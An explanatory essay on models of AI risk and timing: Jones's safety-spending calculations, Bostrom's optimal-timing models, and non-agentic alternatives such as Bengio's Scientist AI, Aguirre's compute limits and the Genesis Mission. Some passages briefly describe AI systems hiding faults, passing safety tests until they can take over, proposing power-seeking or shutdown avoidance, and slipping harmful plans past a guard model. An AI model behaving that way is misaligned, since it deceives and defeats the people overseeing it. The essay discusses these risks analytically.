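The result depends heavily on how well safety spending works, which Jones lists among his open questions. Spending eight percent of American output would mean about $2.5 trillion a year, more than twice what the world invests in AI. The model leaves out the time needed to train researchers and find useful projects, and a field as small as AI safety probably couldn't spend a hundred times as much well within a few years. This is a good reason to increase the budget gradually, but a poor reason not to increase it.

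Jones's spending paper compares safety with ordinary consumption, such as cars and holidays, not with making AI more capable. His 2024 model allows a rough comparison of safety with capability. If γ is 2 and an AI would bring 10 percent growth with a 4 percent chance of killing everyone, making it capable enough to deliver infinite consumption would do only as much good as cutting the risk to about 1.7 percent. So if wealth is the only benefit, a government with a large budget should look for ways to reduce the risk before paying for faster growth. With log utility, the extra capability would be far more valuable than the extra safety.

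Medical progress also reverses the ranking. In the model, using AI to halve the death rate would do much more good than removing the whole 4 percent risk. A government could use this result to defend spending on AI capability, but it would have to show that its money would bring cures sooner, because private firms already spend hundreds of billions on more capable systems.

Since those firms would bear only a small part of the losses in a catastrophe, Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research. The tax would probably also slow AI a little. With γ of 2 and no medical benefit, a year's delay reduces welfare about as much as an extra 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk, so a small reduction in risk from the research would make up for the delay.

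## Bostrom's models of when to build

Jones mostly asks whether society should take the gamble, while Nick Bostrom asks when. Bostrom has given two different answers, which can both be right because they rest on different ethical views. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) takes an impersonal view and finds that even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper, takes a person-affecting view, which here counts only people alive today. It finds that high risks are often worth taking and that long delays are rarely worthwhile.

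### Why the two papers disagree

If humanity would last a billion years after surviving the arrival of superintelligence, delaying it by a century would give up a ten-millionth of that future. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it on average, so on the impersonal view that reduction would be worth a delay of up to 10 million years.

After a century, though, nearly everyone alive today would be dead. On the person-affecting view, that delay deprives them of everything superintelligence could have given them, and the billion years don't count because they would belong to people who don't exist yet.

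### Risky surgery

Bostrom compares building general problem-solving AI to risky surgery, instead of to Russian roulette as some other writers do. His patient has severe heart disease and is considering a bypass. The operation might kill her at once, but the longer she goes without it, the more likely she is to have a fatal heart attack. For humanity, going without the AI means about 170,000 deaths a day.

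His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine would keep everybody's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

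(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97 percent

If people would have only 60 years left with AI instead of 1,400, the risk cutoff falls to 1 − 40 ÷ 60 = 33 percent. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, the cutoff would rise to 66.7 percent for 60 years and 98.6 percent for 1,400.

The sum depends on the average number of years people live, regardless of who gets them. Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the expected share of people whom the launch kills. Under the model, launching would then be justified even if it were certain to kill 97 percent of humanity, as long as the other 3 percent lived for 1,400 years, because that is an average of 42 years per person. Most people would reject that trade, so they must care about something besides average lifespan.

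### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model also includes the option of delaying the launch until it is safer, as a patient might postpone surgery until the surgeons get better at it. Let *m*₀ be people's yearly risk of death before the launch and *m*₁ their yearly risk after it, so that a successful launch gives them 1/*m*₁ more years on average. Let *p* be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and let safety research reduce *p* at a rate of *k* a year.

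Someone who waits a year gets to live that year, and the launch becomes safer by *k* × *p*. But she has a chance *m*₀ of dying first and missing a launch that would have gone well with probability 1 − *p*. Waiting pays as long as:

1 + *kp* ÷ *m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*₁

Multiplying by *m*₁ and collecting the terms with *p* gives:

*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *k*)

With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and *k* = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 19 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, waiting another year is worthwhile, because the extra safety adds 70 years of life expectancy and the chance of dying first takes away 17.5. At 19 percent, the gain and loss are both about 28 years, so the best time to launch is then. A risk that starts at 50 percent and shrinks at this rate falls to 19 percent in ln(0.50 ÷ 0.194) ÷ 0.1 = 9.5 years.

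Appendix A of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the same formula, but the paper describes safety progress as a yearly percentage reduction. A 10 percent yearly reduction corresponds to *k* = 0.105, which makes the best wait 9.4 years.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
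| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who re-ran the model reported the mistake in the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the formula also gives 31.4.

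The optimal wait before launch is short when safety research is fast, because most of the risk is soon removed, but it can also be short when research is slow, because waiting then reduces the risk very little. With safety progress of 1 percent a year, the optimal choice in the model is to launch immediately at a 50 percent risk of killing everyone.

One simplification in Bostrom's model makes waiting look worse than it is. The model gives everyone the same constant 1/40 risk of dying each year. That gets the average remaining lifespan right, but it implies 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, when the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Most people die old, so fewer will die in the next few years than in the model. With the actual death rate of about 0.8 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk from AI falls to about 6 percent. If that risk starts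 at 50 percent, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to nearly 20. This is a slight overestimate, because the people alive today will die at a faster rate as they get older. Even so, someone who cares only about people alive today should probably wait much longer than the times in Bostrom's table.

### The same calculation for humanity

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), a similar model that Bostrom summarises in a footnote, shows how much depends on whose interests count. It weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk of extinction from other causes while humanity waits. The model implies that humanity should wait as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a successful launch exceeds the yearly background risk.

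If *b* is the background danger per year and superintelligence would remove it, this condition becomes *p* > *b* ÷ (*b* + *k*). This is Bostrom's formula with the risk of human extinction in place of the risk of a person's death, and with no risk after the launch. The table assumes that the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| What waiting endangers | Yearly danger | Launch once risk is down to | Best wait |
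|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
| People alive now, at the actual death rate | 0.8% | 6% | 20 years |
| Humanity, in a very dangerous world | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| Humanity, in a safer world | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Humanity, in a very safe world | 0.01% | 0.09% | 59 years |

On the impersonal view, it is usually better to wait longer, because a species is much less likely to die out in a given year than a person is to die. But that doesn't justify waiting forever, and someone who thinks civilisation has a 1 percent chance of destroying itself each year has a reason to hurry even on this view.

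### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes his basic model in several ways. In this table the risk falls by 10 percent a year, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the model | Wait if risk starts at 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
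| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years of life matter less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future years makes people less willing to risk a launch, because most of the benefit is centuries away while the danger is immediate. It adds the discount rate to the formula's denominator, which lowers the risk at which launching becomes better than waiting. The effect is small when safety research is fast but very large when it is slow. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

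Discounting also has a dramatic effect on the choice between now and never. If *d* is the discount rate, the cutoff becomes:

1 − (*m*₁ + *d*) ÷ (*m*₀ + *d*)

Discounting the future by 3 percent a year lowers Bostrom's cutoff from 97 percent to 44 percent. The same formula explains much of the gap between his cutoffs and Jones's. With Jones's discount rate of 1 percent a year, and AI halving a death rate of 1 percent, the formula gives 1 − 1.5 ÷ 2 = 25 percent. This is close to the cutoff Jones finds when extra money is worth little.

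A better life after the launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. With a 3 percent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34 percent. A better future makes it more important both to live until the launch and to survive it. If the improvement is large enough, discounting favors an earlier launch instead of a later one, because impatient people want the good years to start sooner.

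The last change allows for caution. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long, although their average lifespan would stay the same. Bostrom treats this as a sign that extra years are worth less to people who already have many, and uses the utility function

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)

where *x* is a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years. Jones's γ measured how quickly extra money loses its value, while this one does the same for extra years of life. Bostrom sets it at 0.26, based on studies of how people value lives of different lengths. Somebody with this γ would refuse the coin toss but still accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death in return for twice as many years. That seems high for most people. The studies also can't show how anybody would value a life of 1,400 years, since nobody has had one.

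### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait under the basic formula is about four months for somebody with 10 years left to live and nearly 13 years for somebody with 60. These figures understate the difference, because Bostrom took his death rate after the launch from healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. People like that already have this low death rate, so they would lose almost nothing by waiting a few years.

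Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because old and sick people can't wait for better odds, and poor people have less to lose and more to gain. Although poor countries have younger populations, their people still have fewer years left on average.

One view that would favour a later launch is that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life, so extra years after that add little. This would give priority to the young, who still have their seventy years to lose. Bostrom replies that old age seems less worth prolonging because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent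 health.

The argument about poor people is weaker than the one about old people, because it assumes the benefits reach everyone. Even Amodei expects only about half of the new health benefits to reach poor countries within a decade. If a rich person gained 1,400 years and a poor person only 60, the poor person's cutoff would be 33 percent and the rich person's 97 percent. Both would face the same risk of extinction, so giving priority to the worst off would then be a reason for caution.

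### Hurry, then pause

In the models so far, society can launch AGI whenever it likes. A fuller version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds an initial period when nobody can build AGI yet, followed by an optional pause between having a working system and deploying it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about the first four months and 25 percent a year for the next year, then much more slowly.

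On these numbers, pausing for 1.3 years after reaching AGI cuts the risk nearly in half. Five years of research beforehand, reducing the risk by 5 percent a year, cuts it by only 23 percent. Bostrom therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly.

For example, if AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause in the model is 1.3 years. If society could also shorten the five years before AGI, the best plan in the model would be to skip them entirely and still pause for 1.3 years. Skipping them raises the risk at launch from 20 to 26 percent, which means about 470 million more deaths on average among 8 billion people. About 310 million people would die of ordinary causes in five years, so taking the five years is better if only lives are counted. Skipping them is still better in the model, partly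 because its death rate is more than three times too high and partly because it includes the benefit of starting a better life earlier. If the risk starts at 80 percent, the best plan even in the model is to take the full five years and then pause for 2.2 more.

The advice also works only if the pause happens. Bostrom observes that the leading company is ahead by a few months at most, so it couldn't stop for 1.3 years without losing its lead unless its rivals stopped too. A society that hurried to AGI and then couldn't pause would have skipped the slow safety work before AGI and would also miss the faster safety work planned for the pause. Anyone who doubts that companies or governments would stop at that point therefore has a good reason to reject the advice to hurry as well.

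The speed of safety research during the pause is also a guess. The assumption that researchers learn most from the actual system may be right, but the model leaves out the possibility that a more capable system is also better at hiding its faults.

### What safety tests add

A fixed pause wastes time if the system turns out to be safe and may be too short if it isn't. In another version of the model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is. The true risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, each equally likely, for an average of 50 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing a test equals its risk.

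Passing one such test at the very start would lower the estimated risk from 50 to about 20 percent, and failing it would raise the estimate to about 80 percent. Society can then launch early after several passes and keep working after failures.

In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk, because society waits less time before launching systems that look safe. The overall gains are small, at most 3.6 percent in expected utility, but Bostrom deliberately made the tests infrequent and crude.

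In Bostrom's model, the most dangerous systems fail these tests most often, which may not be true of real tests. MIRI worries about a system that behaves well until it can take over. Such a system would pass, and under the model, that result would favor launching it sooner. Bostrom adds that the people in charge must also be willing and able to act on the results.

### Future generations

Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised several objections, and Bostrom answered some of them. The LessWrong user habryka objects to basing the analysis on a person-affecting view. He compares it to advising somebody who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing other people to avoid it. He also points out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. The now-or-never calculation implies that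 a medieval king should have accepted a potion with a 3 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 97 percent chance of killing them all, in which case nobody born since would have existed.

Bostrom replies that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct and wouldn't endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated truth, so it is worth working out what follows from it alone. He adds that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on today's voters than on preventing climate change.

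That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but habryka's example is still a reason not to let the calculation decide. Governments don't have to choose between those two extremes. They can care mostly about people alive now and still think human extinction would be much worse than 8 billion separate deaths.

Someone who gives even a small weight to future people should wait considerably longer to launch than the person-affecting model recommends. The reader who corrected Bostrom's table also asked what would happen if people gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 to 6 percent. Near the launch date that is best for people alive today, waiting longer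 harms them very little but greatly benefits everyone after them.

### What people actually want

Jan Kulveit, another commenter, argues that the model leaves out much of what living people care about. They may want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, or want to live in a world they understand. He also objects that the surgery comparison doesn't account for the patient's own wishes, since in the model a planner decides by adding up years of life.

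Bostrom replies that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He adds that AI could help people understand the world, much of which is already a mystery to them. He agrees that a patient should make the final decision, and says that his analysis only describes the trade-offs. He thinks the wish that the world not end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he hasn't written.

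Many people alive today want humanity to continue after they die, and a person-affecting view can count that wish because those people exist. Bostrom's results therefore depend on measuring people's interests by years of good life, as well as on leaving out future people. A version that counted everything living people want would be harder to calculate, and its optimal waits would probably be longer.

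### Would people live for 1,400 years?

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent accidents and other deaths not caused by ageing. But nobody has yet stopped ageing in people. The next table shows how the waits change with the assumed life expectancy. The 120-year row is roughly how long an average person alive today would have left under Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan. The waits again assume a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

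| Years left with AI | Cutoff for launching now or never | Launch once risk is down to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 6% | 19.5 years |
| 120 | 67% | 13% | 12.9 years |
| 1,400 | 97% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| No limit | 100% | 19% | 9.1 years |

Raising the figure above 1,400 hardly changes the best wait, but a much smaller gain doubles the wait. Slow drug trials matter less than in Jones's model. If the treatments arrived 20 years after the launch, about 60 percent of people would live to get them at Bostrom's death rate, and the now-or-never cutoff would still be about 95 percent.

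Other readers complain that the model treats superintelligence as almost the only way to live much longer. If ordinary medicine slowed ageing first, people would have time to wait. Bostrom agrees, and gives an example in which the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 percent within five years. Launching 50 years from now might then be best, since people would face no more risk of death over those 50 years than they do over 10 years today. In the comments he adds that medicine has made slow progress against ageing, though AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up. He is doubtful about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He thinks there is a decent chance that the freezing already works, but hardly anybody signs up for it.

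Another reader points out that AI could lead to something worse than death, because a few powerful people might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If half of all failures led to 1,400 years of a life as bad as ordinary life is good, the cutoff would fall from 97 to 65 percent.

### No policy follows directly

Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose a launch date, and he lists many ways an attempt to pause could backfire. Kulveit predicts that people will quote the paper as a general argument for speed anyway, and Bostrom concedes this is plausible.

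The models also calculate when to launch AGI rather than what to fund, but they give a government that accepts their numbers a reason to start with safety research. If AGI were ready now with a 50 percent risk, speeding up safety progress from 10 to 50 percent a year would shorten the best wait from 9.4 years to 3.9 and lower the risk at launch from 19 to about 3 percent. That would add about 320 years to everyone's life expectancy, while moving the original schedule forward by a year would add only about 20. Nobody knows what this improvement would cost, or whether money could buy it. But it would bring the benefits sooner and make them more likely, so even somebody who cares only about people alive today has a strong reason to fund safety research.

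## Specialised and non-agentic AI as an alternative

In Bostrom's models, society either launches a superintelligence or waits for one. Some researchers would rather build AI that is less general or doesn't act on its own, and they think it would bring most of the same benefits. If they are right, the case for making general AI society's top priority is much weaker, because it should rest only on benefits that safer and cheaper tools couldn't provide.

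### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which launched the appeal to prohibit superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, AlphaGo excelled only at Go, and a very intelligent chatbot that only answers questions has little autonomy. Aguirre would let companies build all of these, under rules that get stricter as the risk grows. He wants to stop them from building full AGI, which he defines as a system that combines all three properties at the level of top human experts.

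He would do this partly by limiting computing power. No model could use more than 10²⁷ operations in total, a thousand times the training limit in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty, or run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. The speed limit would restrict some systems much more than others, depending on how they work. By his estimate, a model like GPT-4 needs at most about 10¹⁶ operations a second to write as fast as a person thinks, so it could still run at least 10,000 times faster than that. But OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, probably needed about 10²⁰ to solve puzzles at human speed, so the limit would hold it to roughly that speed.

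The chips could help enforce the limits. Each chip could need a licence that expires regularly, so that it stops working unless a regulator renews it. Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.

Aguirre admits that the limits would weaken over time. In image recognition, the computing needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of general systems, a model built at the limit in five years would perform as well as one built today with about 100 times as much computing.

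He therefore also wants strict liability for systems with all three properties, meaning that a company would pay for the harm its system does even if the company was careful. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or came with a reliable guarantee of control.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio would remove the autonomy and keep the rest. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals. One part of it would think up theories to explain the data. Another part would answer questions by averaging over those theories:

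chance of an answer = sum over all theories of (chance the theory is true × chance of the answer if it is)

Suppose people in a town are falling ill, and the system assigns a 70 percent chance that the cause is the water and 30 percent that it is the food. Somebody asks whether boiling the water would halve the number of cases. The chance is 90 percent if the water is the cause and 10 percent if the food is, so the answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 percent. The system could also suggest the test that would best distinguish the two theories, such as sampling the wells. People would take the samples and enter the results.

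An ordinary language model learns to continue text as people would, so it can repeat their lies. The Scientist AI would instead treat "somebody wrote that the water is safe" as a fact to explain. The explanation might be that the water is safe, or that the writer owns the waterworks and wants people to believe it is.

Bengio and colleagues propose several ways to keep the system from developing goals. It would remember nothing from one question to the next. It would also favour short theories, with each extra bit of description halving a theory's starting probability. A hidden agenda that took ten extra bits to describe would make a theory about a thousand times less likely at the start, and a complicated agenda would take many more bits. Each question would have one correct probability given the data, so the system would have no freedom to pick an answer that served some other purpose.

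That last safeguard holds only if training succeeds perfectly, and real training only gets close. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing would bring the system closer to perfect training, so it would get safer as it grew, whereas they think today's systems get riskier. The idea is attractive, but their paper is a research plan and doesn't report a working system.

The Scientist AI would also be a general problem-solver, though it would give advice instead of acting. Anyone who wanted to make building it society's central goal would therefore still be defending the priority claim. Bengio's plan mostly bears on whether the risk is acceptable, while Aguirre also questions whether society needs so much generality in one system.

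### Drexler's services

Aguirre thinks people could combine limited tools into a system that is general as a whole, and he cites the "Comprehensive AI Services" model of the engineer Eric Drexler. In Drexler's model, general capability comes from a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded job with limited time and resources and then stops. If an engineer wanted a new water filter, one service might search the literature, another might propose designs, and a third would test them in simulation. The engineer would then choose which to build. If no existing service could do a job, people would use other services to develop one that could.

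These programs don't need lasting goals of their own, which removes one reason for them to resist being switched off. Drexler's model also partly answers Gebru and Torres's complaint about testing, because each service does only one job.

However, services that develop new AI services are doing AI research, so Good's loop could operate across the whole collection even if each service were bounded. Drexler's model shows how AI could improve quickly without any single machine improving itself, but society would still have to cope with the speed of that improvement.

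### The Genesis Mission

Aguirre suggested a national project to use AI for science, run jointly by the US Department of Energy and the main federal agencies for science and health. In November 2025 President Trump ordered a similar project, the Genesis Mission. The White House said the department would bring the national laboratories' scientists, supercomputers and data into one research system.

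Darío Gil, who leads the mission, wants it to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The country spends about $1 trillion a year on research and development, so if that money is worth spending, even a 0.5 percent improvement would be worth about $5 billion a year. Doubling is much more difficult because it requires growth of about 7 percent a year at a time when good ideas have been getting harder to find.

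The government has also promised roughly five billion dollars. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), published for a summit on 22 July, counts commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. The agencies are contributing datasets and facilities as well as grants, so the total may not all be new money. That total is less than 1 percent of what the four big technology firms planned to spend on data centres and other equipment in 2026.

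Companies have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. But both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). If the reports are right, the mission is displacing research that those funds would have supported.

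By October the department had chosen 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals. Twelve of them share $159 million for larger-scale work. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* reports that one team will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, so that researchers can train better models on it. Another hopes to cut the time it takes to design specialised chips from months to minutes. A fusion company will build a detailed computer model of its demonstration device.

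Most of these are specialised tools, though the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) calls the field "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". But Genesis also involves agentic AI. The White House's list of challenges includes laboratories that run their own experiments and "agentic workflows" for designing parts of nuclear weapons. Companies are also lending the mission their general models, so its results won't clearly show what specialised tools can do alone.

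The mission's results so far are mostly preparation. FedScoop's review of the first year mentions a working platform, about 70 participating organisations and hundreds of datasets that AI can now use, but no scientific discovery. The lack of a discovery isn't a sign of failure, since the department chose its first large group of projects only in July. But it will be hard to tell later whether the mission has failed. MeriTalk reports that Gil and the laboratory directors wouldn't define success by a single big achievement, and there is no agreed way to measure the "productivity and impact" of a whole country's research.

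### Cancer instead of self-improvement

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, wants a much more specific goal. In an opinion column for Townhall on 14 November 2026, he told AI companies to "stop racing toward recursive self-improvement and start curing disease". He wants each leading developer to promise at least 75 percent of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and ordinary Americans. He also wants the president to direct Genesis to cure cancer before the president's term ends, which Thayer calls "very doable".

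The deadline isn't realistic. Trump's term ends in January 2029, about 26 months after the column. Even if AI found an excellent drug immediately, testing it could take most of that time, and cancer is hundreds of diseases that will need many drugs. Thayer argues that a lack of computing power may now be holding back medical discovery more than a lack of ideas. He could be right about discovery, but trials would still be slow.

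At a debate summarised by Slow Boring, the journalist Kelsey Piper predicted much slower progress, with cures continuing to come at about the rate of the past 40 years. She argued that language models do best when they can check their answers, and that much of cancer biology doesn't allow this.

A different problem with Thayer's 75 percent rule is that it doesn't direct any computing to cancer. A company could meet it by selling more chatbots or agents. The rule also limits research's share of computing, but not the amount. Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its computing budget on customers in the first half of 2026. If it cut everything else from 73 percent to 25 percent but tripled its total computing, it would have about as much left for research as before.

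One of the challenges in Genesis is a more modest version of Thayer's idea. The health department will supply data from a national network of cancer centres, and the energy department will use its supercomputers to train models on hundreds of rare types of childhood cancer. A single hospital sees too few children with each type to learn much, and companies have little reason to pay for research on such small groups of patients. A government can help a lot here without building anything close to AGI.

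### Do hard problems need a general agent?

AlphaFold is the best evidence that an AI can do a narrow task well without general training. Aguirre says it used about a 100,000th of the computing that went into GPT-4. He concedes that some narrow tasks, such as driving a car, need wide knowledge. A good driver knows, for example, that a child may follow a ball into the road. For such tasks, he suggests that developers use half of a model's training compute on general training and the other half on one range of tasks.

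The mathematical results of 2026 support building general AI more strongly than they support building autonomous AI, because in most cases the model only had to answer a problem it was given. Aguirre's rules might allow that kind of use, but the thousands of copies that OpenAI ran in parallel on the Navier–Stokes problem are hard to describe as a passive tool.

General systems can also help people who don't know which specialised tool they need. Slow Boring retells a story from OpenAI's Greg Brockman about a man who treated his dog's cancer with a personalised drug. ChatGPT helped the owner find the right people, machines and techniques, though it didn't make the drug itself. This is only one anecdote, but the help it describes required a lot of generality and hardly any autonomy.

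Amodei's virtual biologist would be an agent, but Bengio and colleagues think people can do the experiments a Scientist AI suggests. How much that slows things down depends on the field:

| Work | Time per step without human review | Human review | How much longer each step takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells in a laboratory | 4 weeks | 1 day | 4 percent |
| Testing a change to a program | 1 minute | 1 hour | 61 times as long |

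These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real difference between the fields. Keeping a person in charge adds little delay in medicine, where biological processes are already slow, but it could remove nearly all the speed in software and AI research. This favours specialised and non-agentic AI, because most of the benefits people want from AGI are in medicine and similar fields. The advantage would shrink if robot laboratories ran thousands of experiments at once, since there might not be enough people to review them all.

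Aguirre accepts that relying on tools instead of AGI has a real downside, because "it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases". On a person-affecting view like the one in Bostrom's models, this delay is a very large loss. Aguirre answers that humanity can still build AGI later if it proves to be both safe and necessary.

### Turning an adviser into an agent

Anyone with a good enough advisory AI can turn it into an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve their goal, carrying it out, reporting what happened and asking again. A short program can do this without a person. Bengio and colleagues describe this method themselves and warn that somebody might use it for military or commercial purposes. Developers have already done much the same with language models, first training them to continue text and then giving them tools and the ability to work through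 many steps.

A Scientist AI would be safe only while its owners kept it non-agentic. This is still useful, because if the system has no aims of its own, the danger comes from people who misuse it, and they are easier to find and stop than a fault hidden in every copy. But the protection is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues accept that when people ask for plans of action, the system might suggest gaining power or avoiding shutdown because those steps would help achieve the requested goal.

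Under the proposal, another copy of the Scientist AI would act as a guard, estimating the chance that a proposed action would do harm and blocking it if the chance is too high. The limit would have to be very low. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and the guard allows any with up to a one in a million chance of serious harm. If every action were at that limit, there would be one serious accident a day on average. The guard would also need to detect when an agent had split a harmful plan into steps that looked harmless one at a time.

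An AI that only gives advice can still change the world through its answers. If it predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the AI to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes the incentive to manipulate people, but makes the answer less useful to a regulator who has to publish it.

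### Dangerous tools

A tool can be narrow and passive and still be very dangerous. A model that predicts which molecules are poisonous, so that chemists can avoid them, would also help a poisoner choose one. Aguirre accepts this, and would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it had no autonomy. He would also restrict the public release of powerful models, because users can remove the safety measures. He expects tools to bring more convincing scams, lost jobs and addictive content, and gives "a clear...maybe" on whether people could manage all this.

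The weapons work in Genesis shows that governments want some dangerous tools, and better alignment wouldn't stop them. But AGI would bring the same dangers and add that of losing control. Specialised and non-agentic AI would reduce the total risk if restricting autonomy works, though society would still have to fund plenty of ordinary safety work.

### Would companies stop at tools?

An agent that does a job is usually worth more to a customer than an adviser that explains how to do it. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition favours more agentic systems, and see global coordination as the only solution. They hope that countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get most of the benefits safely. That seems plausible for medicine, but less so for weapons or AI research, where speed matters most.

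Aguirre wants liability to make dangerous systems unprofitable, but he sees that it isn't enough when the damage could exceed what a company is worth, so he adds personal liability for executives, court orders to halt dangerous work, and eventually licences. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could earn an extra $10 billion by making its system autonomous, with a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The average damage is $20 billion, so society would want the company not to do it. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own average loss is only $5 billion, and it would go ahead.

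Without such laws, tools will probably compete well only where human review adds little delay. A drug company may be satisfied with AI that only advises, because its scientists have to wait for cells to grow anyway. A software company that refuses to use agents would fall behind within months. Governments that favour tools can pay for data that no company would collect alone, even before they agree on any limits. The larger RNA database could be as useful as the shared protein data behind AlphaFold, but anyone building AGI could train on it too.

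## National programmes and the argument from rivalry

The Genesis Mission divides its money among hundreds of projects, most of them specialised. Japan's trade ministry came closer to the priority claim in 1982, when it launched a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. It called them the fifth generation, after four generations of ordinary computers, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips.

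### Japan's bet on logic

The planners wanted machines that could hold a conversation, translate between Japanese and English, understand pictures and give expert advice. They hoped these machines would raise productivity, save energy and help Japan cope with an ageing population. The government spent about $400 million, and the big electronics companies lent researchers to a new institute in Tokyo.

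The institute based its work on logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules instead of spelling out each step, and the computer looks for a chain of them that answers a question. Suppose it has the facts that Mrs Mori takes warfarin and that warfarin thins the blood, and the rule that nobody on a blood thinner should take aspirin. It can then work out that Mrs Mori shouldn't take aspirin. Computers of the time could make up to about 100,000 of these inferences a second, and the project aimed for at least 100 million. To reach that speed, the institute designed parallel machines, in which many processors work at once, for instance by each trying a different rule.

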